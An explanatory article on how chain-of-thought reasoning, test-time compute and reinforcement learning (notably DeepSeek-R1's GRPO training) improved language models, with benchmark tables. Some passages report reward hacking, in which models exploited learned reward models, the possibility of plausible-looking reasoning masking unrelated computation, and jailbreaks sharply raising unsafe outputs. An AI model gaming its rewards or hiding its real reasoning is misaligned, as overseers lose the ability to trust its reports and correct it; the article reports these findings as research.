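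Pfau and colleagues wrote that commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens on common tests, but some later large models do benefit. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), adding 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's score on a task called 2-fact addition from 21.1 to 24.1 per cent. Adding 50 tokens of counting upwards raised the score of Kimi K2, another large open model, from 27.3 to 35.6 per cent. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer, because before the question the model had nothing to work on.

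Whether the words matter depends on the problem. In a long enough cup problem, the text has to keep track of the arrangement, but people don't have to be able to read it. A model could name the 120 arrangements with 120 arbitrary words and do just as well. If a problem splits into parallel parts, the text may carry no information, and Pfau and colleagues warn that a model could then write plausible reasoning while computing something unrelated. They showed that this is possible on artificial tasks with special training, but not that models do it on ordinary questions.

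### Familiar pieces, facts and checks

Written steps can also help with problems that need no more depth than a model has. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) treats a chain of thought as a series of smaller questions, each built from the earlier questions and answers. Its example is 7 × 26:

7 × 2 = 14
14 × 10 = 140
7 × 6 = 42
140 + 42 = 182

There are 810 products of a one-digit and a two-digit number, leaving out zero, but only 81 products of two single digits. A model that knows those 81, and can add and multiply by ten, can solve all 810 without having seen them. This is a better explanation than circuit depth for why steps help with the baker's rolls.

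Written steps can also help a model combine facts. To give the birth year of the author of *Middlemarch*, a model has to identify George Eliot before it can look up 1819. If it answers directly, both look-ups have to happen in sequence within one pass through its layers. If it writes the name first, the second look-up can start from the text. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models can learn to chain facts without writing them down, but only with a lot of training data, and that longer chains need more layers. Writing facts down therefore plausibly reduces the training data and number of layers needed, although comparing the same model with and without the written facts would give more direct evidence. The gain should be small for questions that need only one fact, which fits the weak results on everyday knowledge in 2022.

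A chain of thought also lets a model check its work and change course. In some of the training examples that Pfau and colleagues wrote, the model added up one digit of three items and went on to the next digit only if the sum was zero. A model that writes only dots can't follow such a plan, because what to do next depends on a result that is not in the text yet. The theorem on polynomial steps covers much longer searches with dead ends and retries, provided that an ordinary program could complete them in polynomial time. It doesn't show that models learn to search well. In the cup example, the model can check its answer by undoing the six swaps in reverse order, starting from A D E B C. If the result is not A B C D E, it can go through the list again before it answers.

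## OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the price of longer thinking

The prompts of 2022 brought out reasoning that models had already learned from human writing. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to write longer chains of thought, notice its mistakes and try another approach when the first one fails. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose chat model. In the table, Codeforces is a website for programming contests, with ratings like those in chess, and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

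| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt (%) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, vote over 64 attempts (%) | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt (%) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, vote over 64 attempts (%) | 56.1 | 78.3 | 78.0 |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| Codeforces percentile | 11 | 62 | 89 |
| MMLU, one attempt (%) | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

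The main text of the announcement gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12 per cent, while the appendix gives 9.3. In one attempt, o1 solved about 11 of the 15 problems and GPT-4o solved fewer than two by either figure. OpenAI also had people with PhDs answer the GPQA Diamond questions, and o1 outscored them.

The gains were largest on problems that take several steps of calculation. On GPQA Diamond, o1 raised the physics score from 59.5 to 92.8 per cent but the biology score only from 61.6 to 69.2. People who compared answers for OpenAI without knowing which model had written them preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. Voting over 64 attempts added nine points to o1's score on AIME but less than one on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test on which wrong attempts can easily arrive at the same option.

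### What the announcement left out

The model available to the public that day was o1-preview, which scored 44.6 per cent on AIME, compared with 74.4 per cent for o1. Unless it stated otherwise, OpenAI had tested o1 at its highest setting for test-time compute. OpenAI did not publish the model's size, its training data or the details of the training algorithm, and it hid the raw chain of thought from users. Since o1 and GPT-4o may differ in more than reasoning training, we cannot tell from the table how much of the gain came from that training.

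The announcement also gave no figures for efficiency, as ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, pointed out a day later. According to its *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI could have let developers choose how long the model thinks, but had fixed the thinking time at one level and kept that level hidden. A single score means little for such a model, because the score depends on how much computation the tester allows. On ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, o1-preview solved 21.2 per cent of the public tasks and took 4.2 minutes per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic, solved 21 per cent and took 0.3 minutes.

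### What a logarithmic curve costs

OpenAI did publish two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME. In one, accuracy rises with the computation spent on reinforcement learning. In the other, it rises with the computation spent on thinking about each question. Both have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step to the right multiplies the computation by the same factor, and in both the points rise fairly steadily. As a formula, this is roughly

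A(C) = a + b · log₁₀ C

where A is accuracy, C is computation, and a and b are constants. The gain from one budget to a larger one is then

A(C₂) − A(C₁) = b · log₁₀(C₂ / C₁)

so only the ratio of the two budgets matters. Equal gains need equal multiples of spending.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 30 per cent of questions correctly when it spends one cent on each, and that every tenfold increase in spending adds 15 points. It reaches 45 per cent at ten cents, 60 per cent at one dollar, 75 per cent at ten dollars and 90 per cent at a hundred dollars. The first 15-point gain costs an extra nine cents per question, and the last costs an extra ninety dollars. If the price of computation falls to a tenth, the user gets another 15 points for the same money.

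Training costs a developer money once, while thinking costs money with every question. If raising training spending from $1 million to $10 million and raising thinking spending from one cent to ten cents per question each added 15 points, training would be the cheaper choice for any model that answers more than 100 million questions. For a rare and valuable problem, longer thinking is cheaper. Noam Brown of OpenAI made this case on launch day, in a remark quoted in *o1* (2024). He wrote that the model thought for seconds but that later versions should think for hours, days or even weeks, and that people would accept a higher cost for a new cancer drug or a better battery.

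One reason for a logarithmic curve is that problems differ in difficulty. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten needs 7 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, it needs 69, and if it succeeds once in a thousand, it needs 693. If a test has about the same number of problems at each of these difficulty levels, every tenfold increase in attempts gives the model at least an even chance of solving each problem in another group of about the same size. This assumes that there is a way to recognise a correct attempt.

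This explanation doesn't require reasoning training, and a similar curve had already appeared without it. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each ARC-AGI task and kept those that worked on the task's own examples. He scored 43 per cent, while GPT-4o answering normally scored 9 per cent on the public tasks. When he varied the number of programs, accuracy rose with the logarithm of that number. ARC Prize estimated that beating the test by this kind of search would take more than 100 million programs per task. A logarithmic curve is therefore good evidence that more computation helps, but not of how well a model uses it.

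### Longer chains, more attempts and a judge

A model can use test-time compute on one longer chain or on many separate attempts. With separate attempts, either a vote, as in self-consistency, or a verifier selects the answer. A verifier is a program or a second model that checks whether an answer is correct.

OpenAI's o1 scored 74 per cent on AIME with one attempt per problem, 83 per cent with a vote over 64 attempts, and 93 per cent when a trained scoring model chose among 1,000. In a version of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, a model built from o1 could submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points when OpenAI selected the submissions with tests and a scoring model, and would have averaged 156 with a random selection. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, without OpenAI selecting among its programs. The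 contest's own tests identified the successful ones, and such tests can't be relied on outside a contest.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that a small model with more test-time compute could outperform one 14 times as large on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open model on 1,000 worked examples, then made it extend a single chain of reasoning. Whenever the model produced the signal to stop thinking, their software replaced it with the word "Wait", after which the model often checked its work again. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 50 to 57 per cent. That is only two more problems out of thirty, but the gain required no additional training.

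In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare sequential and parallel approaches to competitive programming at equal token budgets. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance and tested it on 456 hard contest problems. In the sequential version, the model works in rounds rather than in one unbroken chain. It writes a program, checks it eight times and, if any check finds a fault, repairs the program and starts the next round. In the parallel version, the model writes up to 16 programs independently and the system picks the one that passes the most checks.

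At about 160,000 tokens per problem, the sequential version solved roughly 49 per cent of problems and the parallel version 45 per cent. Each repair uses what the last check found, whereas a new attempt starts from scratch. Parallel attempts are faster because they can run at the same time. Sequential repair stopped helping at about 55 per cent, and the researchers got beyond that only by running 16 repair sequences in parallel. The last column of the table is calculated from their approximate figures.

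| Method | Tokens per problem | Solved (%) | Points gained per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60,000 | 34 | |
| Rounds of repair | 160,000 | 49 | 35 |
| More rounds of repair | 500,000 | 55 | 12 |
| 16 sequences of up to 16 rounds | 7,600,000 | 61 | 5 |

The gains shrink even on a logarithmic scale, so a user who extrapolated from the first two rows would greatly overestimate the fourth. On a true logarithmic curve, the last column would be the same in every row.

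Some of the system's failures come from the judge that checks its programs. Zhang and colleagues ran an earlier version of the model with eight independent attempts per problem. At least one attempt was correct on 54 per cent of the problems, but the system picked a correct one on only 48 per cent, even with eight checks of each program, and on 43 per cent with one check. When a check wrongly rejects a correct program, the repair can also damage it, so the system prefers the earlier version in a tie.

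Zhang and colleagues also found a curve like the first of OpenAI's charts. As reinforcement learning went on, the model wrote longer chains, and accuracy rose with the logarithm of their average length. They describe this as a pattern in their own experiments, not a general law. Training on longer chains soon took too much computation, because doubling a chain's length can quadruple the computation needed for attention. When chains averaged about 100,000 tokens, one training step took around four hours on 256 chips.

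### o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1

In December 2024, OpenAI presented o3, the successor to o1 (it skipped the name o2 to avoid a clash with the mobile phone company). ARC Prize tested an early version, now known as o3-preview, on 100 non-public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, on which GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent and o1-preview 18 per cent. ARC Prize used two budgets, at OpenAI's direction. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) gives these results, with costs based on prices that were corrected later.

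| Attempts per task | Total tokens | Score (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7 | $26 |
| 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize called this "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". Scores had taken four years to rise from 0 per cent with GPT-3 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o, and ARC Prize believed that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have closed the remaining gap. Paying a person costs about $5 per task, so even the cheaper run was more expensive.

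The larger budget raised the score by 11.8 points with 172 times the computation, or about five points for each tenfold increase. Dividing the tokens by the tasks and attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer chains of thought. With only six attempts per task, o3-preview already scored 75.7 per cent. OpenAI did not disclose how the system combined the attempts. ARC Prize speculated that it searched through possible chains of thought, with a second model as judge.

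There are two reasons to be careful with the scores. First, OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75 per cent of the public training tasks for ARC-AGI-1. These tasks are similar to the ones in the test, though not the same, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Second, other methods could also score highly. ARC Prize noted that a large combination of specialised, low-compute programs from its own competition could reach 81 per cent on a separate private set.

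The costs are also less certain than the table suggests, because o3-preview never had a price. ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by another model's price, and twice recalculated the cost of the same run using a different model. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original figure of $6,677 for 400 public tasks at the smaller budget, or about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, which raised the assumed price per token tenfold. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that the estimate for the larger budget rose from about $3,000 per task to possibly $30,000. The current figures assume o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens.

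### The o3 that people could buy

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored much lower. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it solved 41 per cent of the same kind of private tasks at low reasoning effort and 53 per cent at medium. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model, with less test-time compute than o3-preview and additional tuning for chat. It had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI, although some exposure is likely because many of the tasks are public. Because so much changed at once, the lower score does not show how much the special training had helped o3-preview. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test released in March 2025, the released o3 scored below 3 per cent.

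At high effort, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82 per cent of those right. ARC Prize warned against using that figure, because the easier tasks tended to finish first. On tasks that o3 solved at both medium and high effort, it consistently used more tokens at high effort to reach the same answer. Wrong answers also tended to be longer than correct ones, but the extra length may not have caused the errors, since o3 takes longer on hard problems and also gets them wrong more often.

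### The fall in price

The December 2024 scores soon became much cheaper to match. The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 75 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.49 per task, about the same score as o3-preview's smaller run at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. A few months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent at $0.52 per task, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. That is more than ten points above the run that cost $4,560 per task, at less than one eight-thousandth of the cost and about a tenth of what ARC Prize paid people per task.

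Since then, the test has stopped distinguishing between leading models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries from June to November 2026 with the same score, 98.5 per cent. One is Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models.

The price fell for several reasons. Better models need fewer attempts and fewer tokens, and tokens now cost less than the $80 per million assumed for o3-preview. Developers have also had years to train on public puzzles of this kind, so the price has probably fallen more on ARC-AGI-1 than it has for unfamiliar problems of the same difficulty. Specialised systems can be cheaper still. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2025 competition scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task. The released o3 had scored 2.9 per cent at $2.52 per task, on a different set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

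### Effort as a setting

OpenAI had decided how much thinking o1-preview did. In January 2025, it released o3-mini with three levels of reasoning effort to choose from, and the full o3 followed with the same three. Qwen3, released that year by the Chinese company Alibaba, combined a thinking mode and a direct mode in one model, as Zhang and colleagues note, so users no longer needed a separate reasoning model for hard questions.

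By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had six reasoning levels, from "none" to "max". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares them on ARC-AGI-3, the version of the test made of small interactive games. ARC Prize used two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. The costs are for a whole run.

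| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The highest effort setting was the cheapest on both harnesses. More thinking always uses more tokens on a single question, but a game takes many moves, each requiring another request. A model that works out the rules early probably needs fewer moves, which can save more than the extra thinking costs. Higher effort didn't always produce a higher score, since Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort on the Standard harness.

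Memory mattered more than effort in this test. The lowest effort setting with the Provider Adapter harness beat the best result with the Standard harness by 34 points. OpenAI had reported a similar finding for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. Keeping earlier reasoning and condensing long histories roughly tripled that model's score, and it thought less before each move because it did not have to work out the same things again.

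On tests made up of separate puzzles, the highest effort settings now add little. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and max effort. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 88.3 per cent at high effort and 90.4 per cent at max. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows that models' scores tend to level off as thinking time increases.

Users therefore have to choose a model and an effort level together. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, and advertised "more capability on demand" in *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Terra, the middle size, was meant for everyday work. But Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for every effort level of Terra, some setting of Sol or Luna either scored higher at no extra cost or matched its score for less. Medium effort can also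 be enough. In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI claims that Sol beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 13.1 points on a test of long professional tasks. At medium effort, according to OpenAI, Sol still won by 11.4 points, for about a quarter of Fable 5's estimated cost.

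## How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-documented case of such training because OpenAI did not publish the details of how it trained o1. DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which it revised a year later. In September 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called the model "quite influential" among people who work on AI.

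DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. For R1, the version meant for users, it alternated between reinforcement learning and training on worked examples.

### Attempts and checks

R1-Zero received each training question in a short template with instructions to reason first, then answer, and to put tags around each part. The model wrote 16 separate attempts at each question. A program scored them by comparing the final answer with the known one for mathematics problems and by running the code on test cases for programming problems. Attempts also earned a reward for using the tags correctly.

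DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It also did not use a second neural network to score answers to the reasoning tasks, because it had seen models exploit such networks during large-scale training. This is called reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

### One update, worked through

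Suppose the model writes eight attempts at the baker's problem and two of them reach the right answer, 119. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. If all eight use the tags correctly, they all get the same format reward, so it doesn't affect how they compare.

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), converts each reward r_i into an advantage A_i, which measures how well an attempt did compared with the rest of its group:

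A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

G is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433, so the advantages are

correct attempts: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
wrong attempts: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The update then adjusts the parameters to make the two correct attempts more probable and the six wrong ones less probable.

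Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whatever it contributed. If one attempt correctly calculates 408 rolls but doesn't subtract the 289 sold, the multiplication still gets −0.58. But the same multiplication appears in the two correct attempts, where it gets +1.73 each time, so on balance the update makes it more likely. Stopping at 408 appears only in a wrong attempt and becomes less likely. Over many questions, the steps that tend to lead to correct answers become more likely, even though the program never checks them.

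The size of the push depends on how many attempts succeed.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean. The difference in the formula is then zero for every attempt, and the model learns nothing about which attempts to prefer. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the software needs a safeguard against dividing by it.)

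The model therefore learns little from very hard problems. If it solves a problem once in ten tries on average, a group of 16 attempts has about an 81 per cent chance of containing at least one success. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries, that chance falls to 1.6 per cent. Training depends on successes the model can already produce by chance, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether training creates new ability.

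An earlier method, STaR (2022), also trained models on their own successes. The model writes chains of thought, the software keeps those that lead to correct answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Then the cycle repeats. On the baker's problem, STaR would train on the two correct attempts and discard the other six. GRPO also uses the failures, and it gives a rare success more weight than a common one.

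### The full objective

The advantage is one part of a longer formula, which training tries to maximise:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i ( min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_i ) ]

ρ_i = π_θ(o_i | q) / π_old(o_i | q)

D_i = π_ref(o_i | q) / π_θ(o_i | q) − log(π_ref(o_i | q) / π_θ(o_i | q)) − 1

The symbols mean the following:

- q is a question, and o_i is the i-th of the G attempts at it.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, and π_θ(o_i | q) is the probability that the current model writes o_i in response to q.
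- π_old is the model as it was when it wrote the attempts, so ρ_i measures how much more probable an attempt has become since then.
- clip keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.
- π_ref is a reference copy of the model. D_i is zero when the current model gives the attempt the same probability as the reference copy, and grows as the two move apart. β sets how much this counts.
- E is the average over questions and groups of attempts.

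The ratio ρ_i matters because the model learns from attempts that an earlier version of it wrote. R1-Zero produced 8,192 attempts at a time and then learned from them in 16 batches of 512, so its parameters had already changed by the time it reached the second batch.

Clipping limits how far the model can move on the basis of a few samples. If ε is 0.2, making a correct attempt more probable improves the objective only until the attempt is 20 per cent more probable than before. Making a wrong attempt less probable likewise helps only until it is 20 per cent less probable. In the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10. Clipping then affects a correct attempt only once it is more than 11 times as probable as before, and never limits how much less probable the model can make a wrong attempt. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, lower values of ε cut off learning from many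 tokens, while higher ones can make training unstable.

DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. The model could therefore move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, but only gradually.

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second model to predict the final reward from a partial attempt. That model is usually about as large as the one being trained, and the reward is especially hard to predict for long chains of thought, because later steps may contradict earlier ones. GRPO doesn't need this second model because it compares attempts with one another. In DeepSeek's test on mathematics problems, PPO performed almost as well as GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefit is that it takes less memory, computation and tuning.

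### What changed during training

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. In each step it made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent with a single attempt per question, and voting among several attempts raised it to 86.7 per cent. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the easier levels soon reached 90 to 95 per cent and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55 to 90 per cent over the full training run.

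Some of the AIME problems might have been in the training data. DeepSeek used only competitions from before 2023 for post-training and removed texts that shared a sequence of ten words with a test question, but it acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases. AIME 2025 is a better test because it took place after R1's training. R1 solved 75 per cent of those problems, compared with 80 per cent for o1.

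R1-Zero's chains of thought also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. No reward encouraged length, so training probably reinforced longer attempts because they reached the right answer more often. DeepSeek also raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that both length and accuracy jumped as a result. At least part of the growth therefore depended on a decision by the developers, although Guo and colleagues attribute it only to the model's own adaptation.

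Training also had unwanted effects. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and the model sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one chain of thought. DeepSeek-V3-Base had learned from both languages, and the rewards did not penalize mixing them.

### The "aha moment"

During training, R1-Zero increasingly checked its work, returned to earlier steps and tried other approaches. To measure this, three experts chose words that often signal reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold. This is a rough measure, because chains of thought also became much longer and the list included ordinary words such as "but" and "however".

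The best-known example comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The model had to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. It squared both sides twice and got an equation with x⁴ in it. Later it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returned to the original equation and squared both sides again. The published excerpt ends there, so it doesn't show whether starting over led to the right answer.

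Guo and colleagues regard this as a distinct change in the model's reasoning. They point to the word "wait", which was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Critics objected that base models wrote such self-corrections before any reinforcement learning. If so, training made an existing behavior more common and perhaps more useful. The timing is also hard to interpret, because the spikes came around the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit, which gave the model more room to reconsider.

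DeepSeek's account partly supports the critics. The base model's pretraining data already contained written reasoning, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models. To check whether copied reasoning explained the results, DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released before o1. It scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and 18.1 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 per cent for the ordinary chat version. The gains are therefore unlikely to depend on text from earlier reasoning models, but they could still have come from human-written corrections.

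The choice of base model also mattered. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one brought no meaningful gains on AIME, and these models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Reinforcement learning worked on larger models and on the small Qwen model that already specialised in mathematics, which suggests that it needs a fairly capable base model.

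### Turning R1-Zero into R1

R1-Zero solved difficult problems but was a poor assistant. To build R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and trained it in four stages:

- It fine-tuned the model on thousands of long chains of thought. R1-Zero had written the originals, and people and another DeepSeek model had rewritten them in a conversational style.
- It applied reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and added a reward for staying in one language.
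- It had the resulting model write many answers, kept the correct ones and used them for another round of fine-tuning. This produced about 600,000 examples of reasoning, to which it added 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation.
- It applied reinforcement learning again, this time with rewards for helpfulness and safety as well as correct answers.

The third stage resembles one round of STaR on a very large scale. The table below compares R1-Zero with the model after each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's.

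| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | IF-Eval (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1 gained most of its mathematical ability before the last stage of training, which mainly made it a better assistant. R1 still scored below R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond after that stage.

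The language reward was the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, it kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted this to make the reasoning readable. DeepSeek also chose to have R1 write its chains of thought as "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

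The helpfulness and safety rewards came from neural networks, which DeepSeek had avoided using to reward reasoning. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with more training the model began to exploit them. In one experiment, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, similarly explains the order of the stages by noting that such rewards became feasible only once the earlier stages had established the model's reasoning. The helpfulness reward was based only on the final answer, but the safety reward also covered the chain of thought. Rewarding the chain can affect how useful it is for monitoring.

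The safety training was easy to get around. When DeepSeek added jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions) to its test questions, the share of unsafe responses rose from 25.2 to 85.9 per cent for R1 without an external filter. For DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model built on the same base, it rose from 17.6 to 36.4 per cent.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step-by-step rewards and tree search

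A single reward at the end doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. Process supervision, which researchers had developed for mathematics by 2023, also rewards sound intermediate steps. It usually uses a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step. In the attempt that stopped at 408 rolls, such a model could score the multiplication as correct and mark only the missing subtraction as a mistake.

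DeepSeek tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them. Outside simple arithmetic, it is hard to define what counts as one step. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be unreliable and people cannot label enough steps by hand. Finally, the model in training learns to exploit the reward model, which then needs retraining. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers, when the model is no longer training and so cannot learn to exploit their mistakes.

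DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. The software divides an answer into parts, explores different continuations of each part, and uses a value model to estimate which are promising. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has legal moves. Even with ten plausible choices for each token, there are 10²⁰ possible passages of 20 tokens. DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. It was also hard to train a value model good enough to keep improving the results each round.

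These were early experiments at one company, and *DeepSeek-R1* does not claim that either method is a dead end.

### What it cost

DeepSeek estimates that training cost $294,000, assuming $2 per chip per hour. Of this, $202,000 went to training R1-Zero for around 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, or about four cents per attempt. The later training of R1 cost $82,000, and producing the examples for fine-tuning cost $10,000.

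The total is less than a third of the $1 million that Ege Erdil of Epoch AI had estimated for R1's reinforcement learning. It excludes the cost of pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base and of preparatory experiments with a smaller model on other chips. It therefore reflects what a company could spend to add reasoning to a strong base model it already had, not the cost of building R1 from nothing.

### Distillation into small models

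DeepSeek also used its roughly 800,000 fine-tuning examples to train smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. In this process, called distillation, a small model learns to predict, token by token, what a stronger model wrote. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the small models.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 |
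| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 |

The smallest model beat GPT-4o by almost 20 points on AIME but did much worse on GPQA Diamond, which requires more scientific knowledge. Distillation evidently passed on mathematical reasoning more easily than facts.

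To test whether a small model could do as well by learning from its own attempts, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0 per cent on AIME, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6 per cent. One likely reason is that distillation gives a model much more information. The distilled model learned from every token of examples that averaged about 5,400 tokens, whereas reinforcement learning provided little more than a mark of right or wrong for each attempt. But distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so DeepSeek thinks further advances at the frontier may still need larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

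### What the recipes of 2026 changed

R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. It also improved only modestly on DeepSeek-V3 in software engineering, where DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning because each check took too long. By 2026, developers were training models on longer tasks with tools. An attempt at such a task includes the model's actions as well as its reasoning, and the reward can depend on the result, such as whether a program the model repaired passes its tests. GRPO's formula still works, but a single reward after hundreds of actions gives little information about which actions helped.

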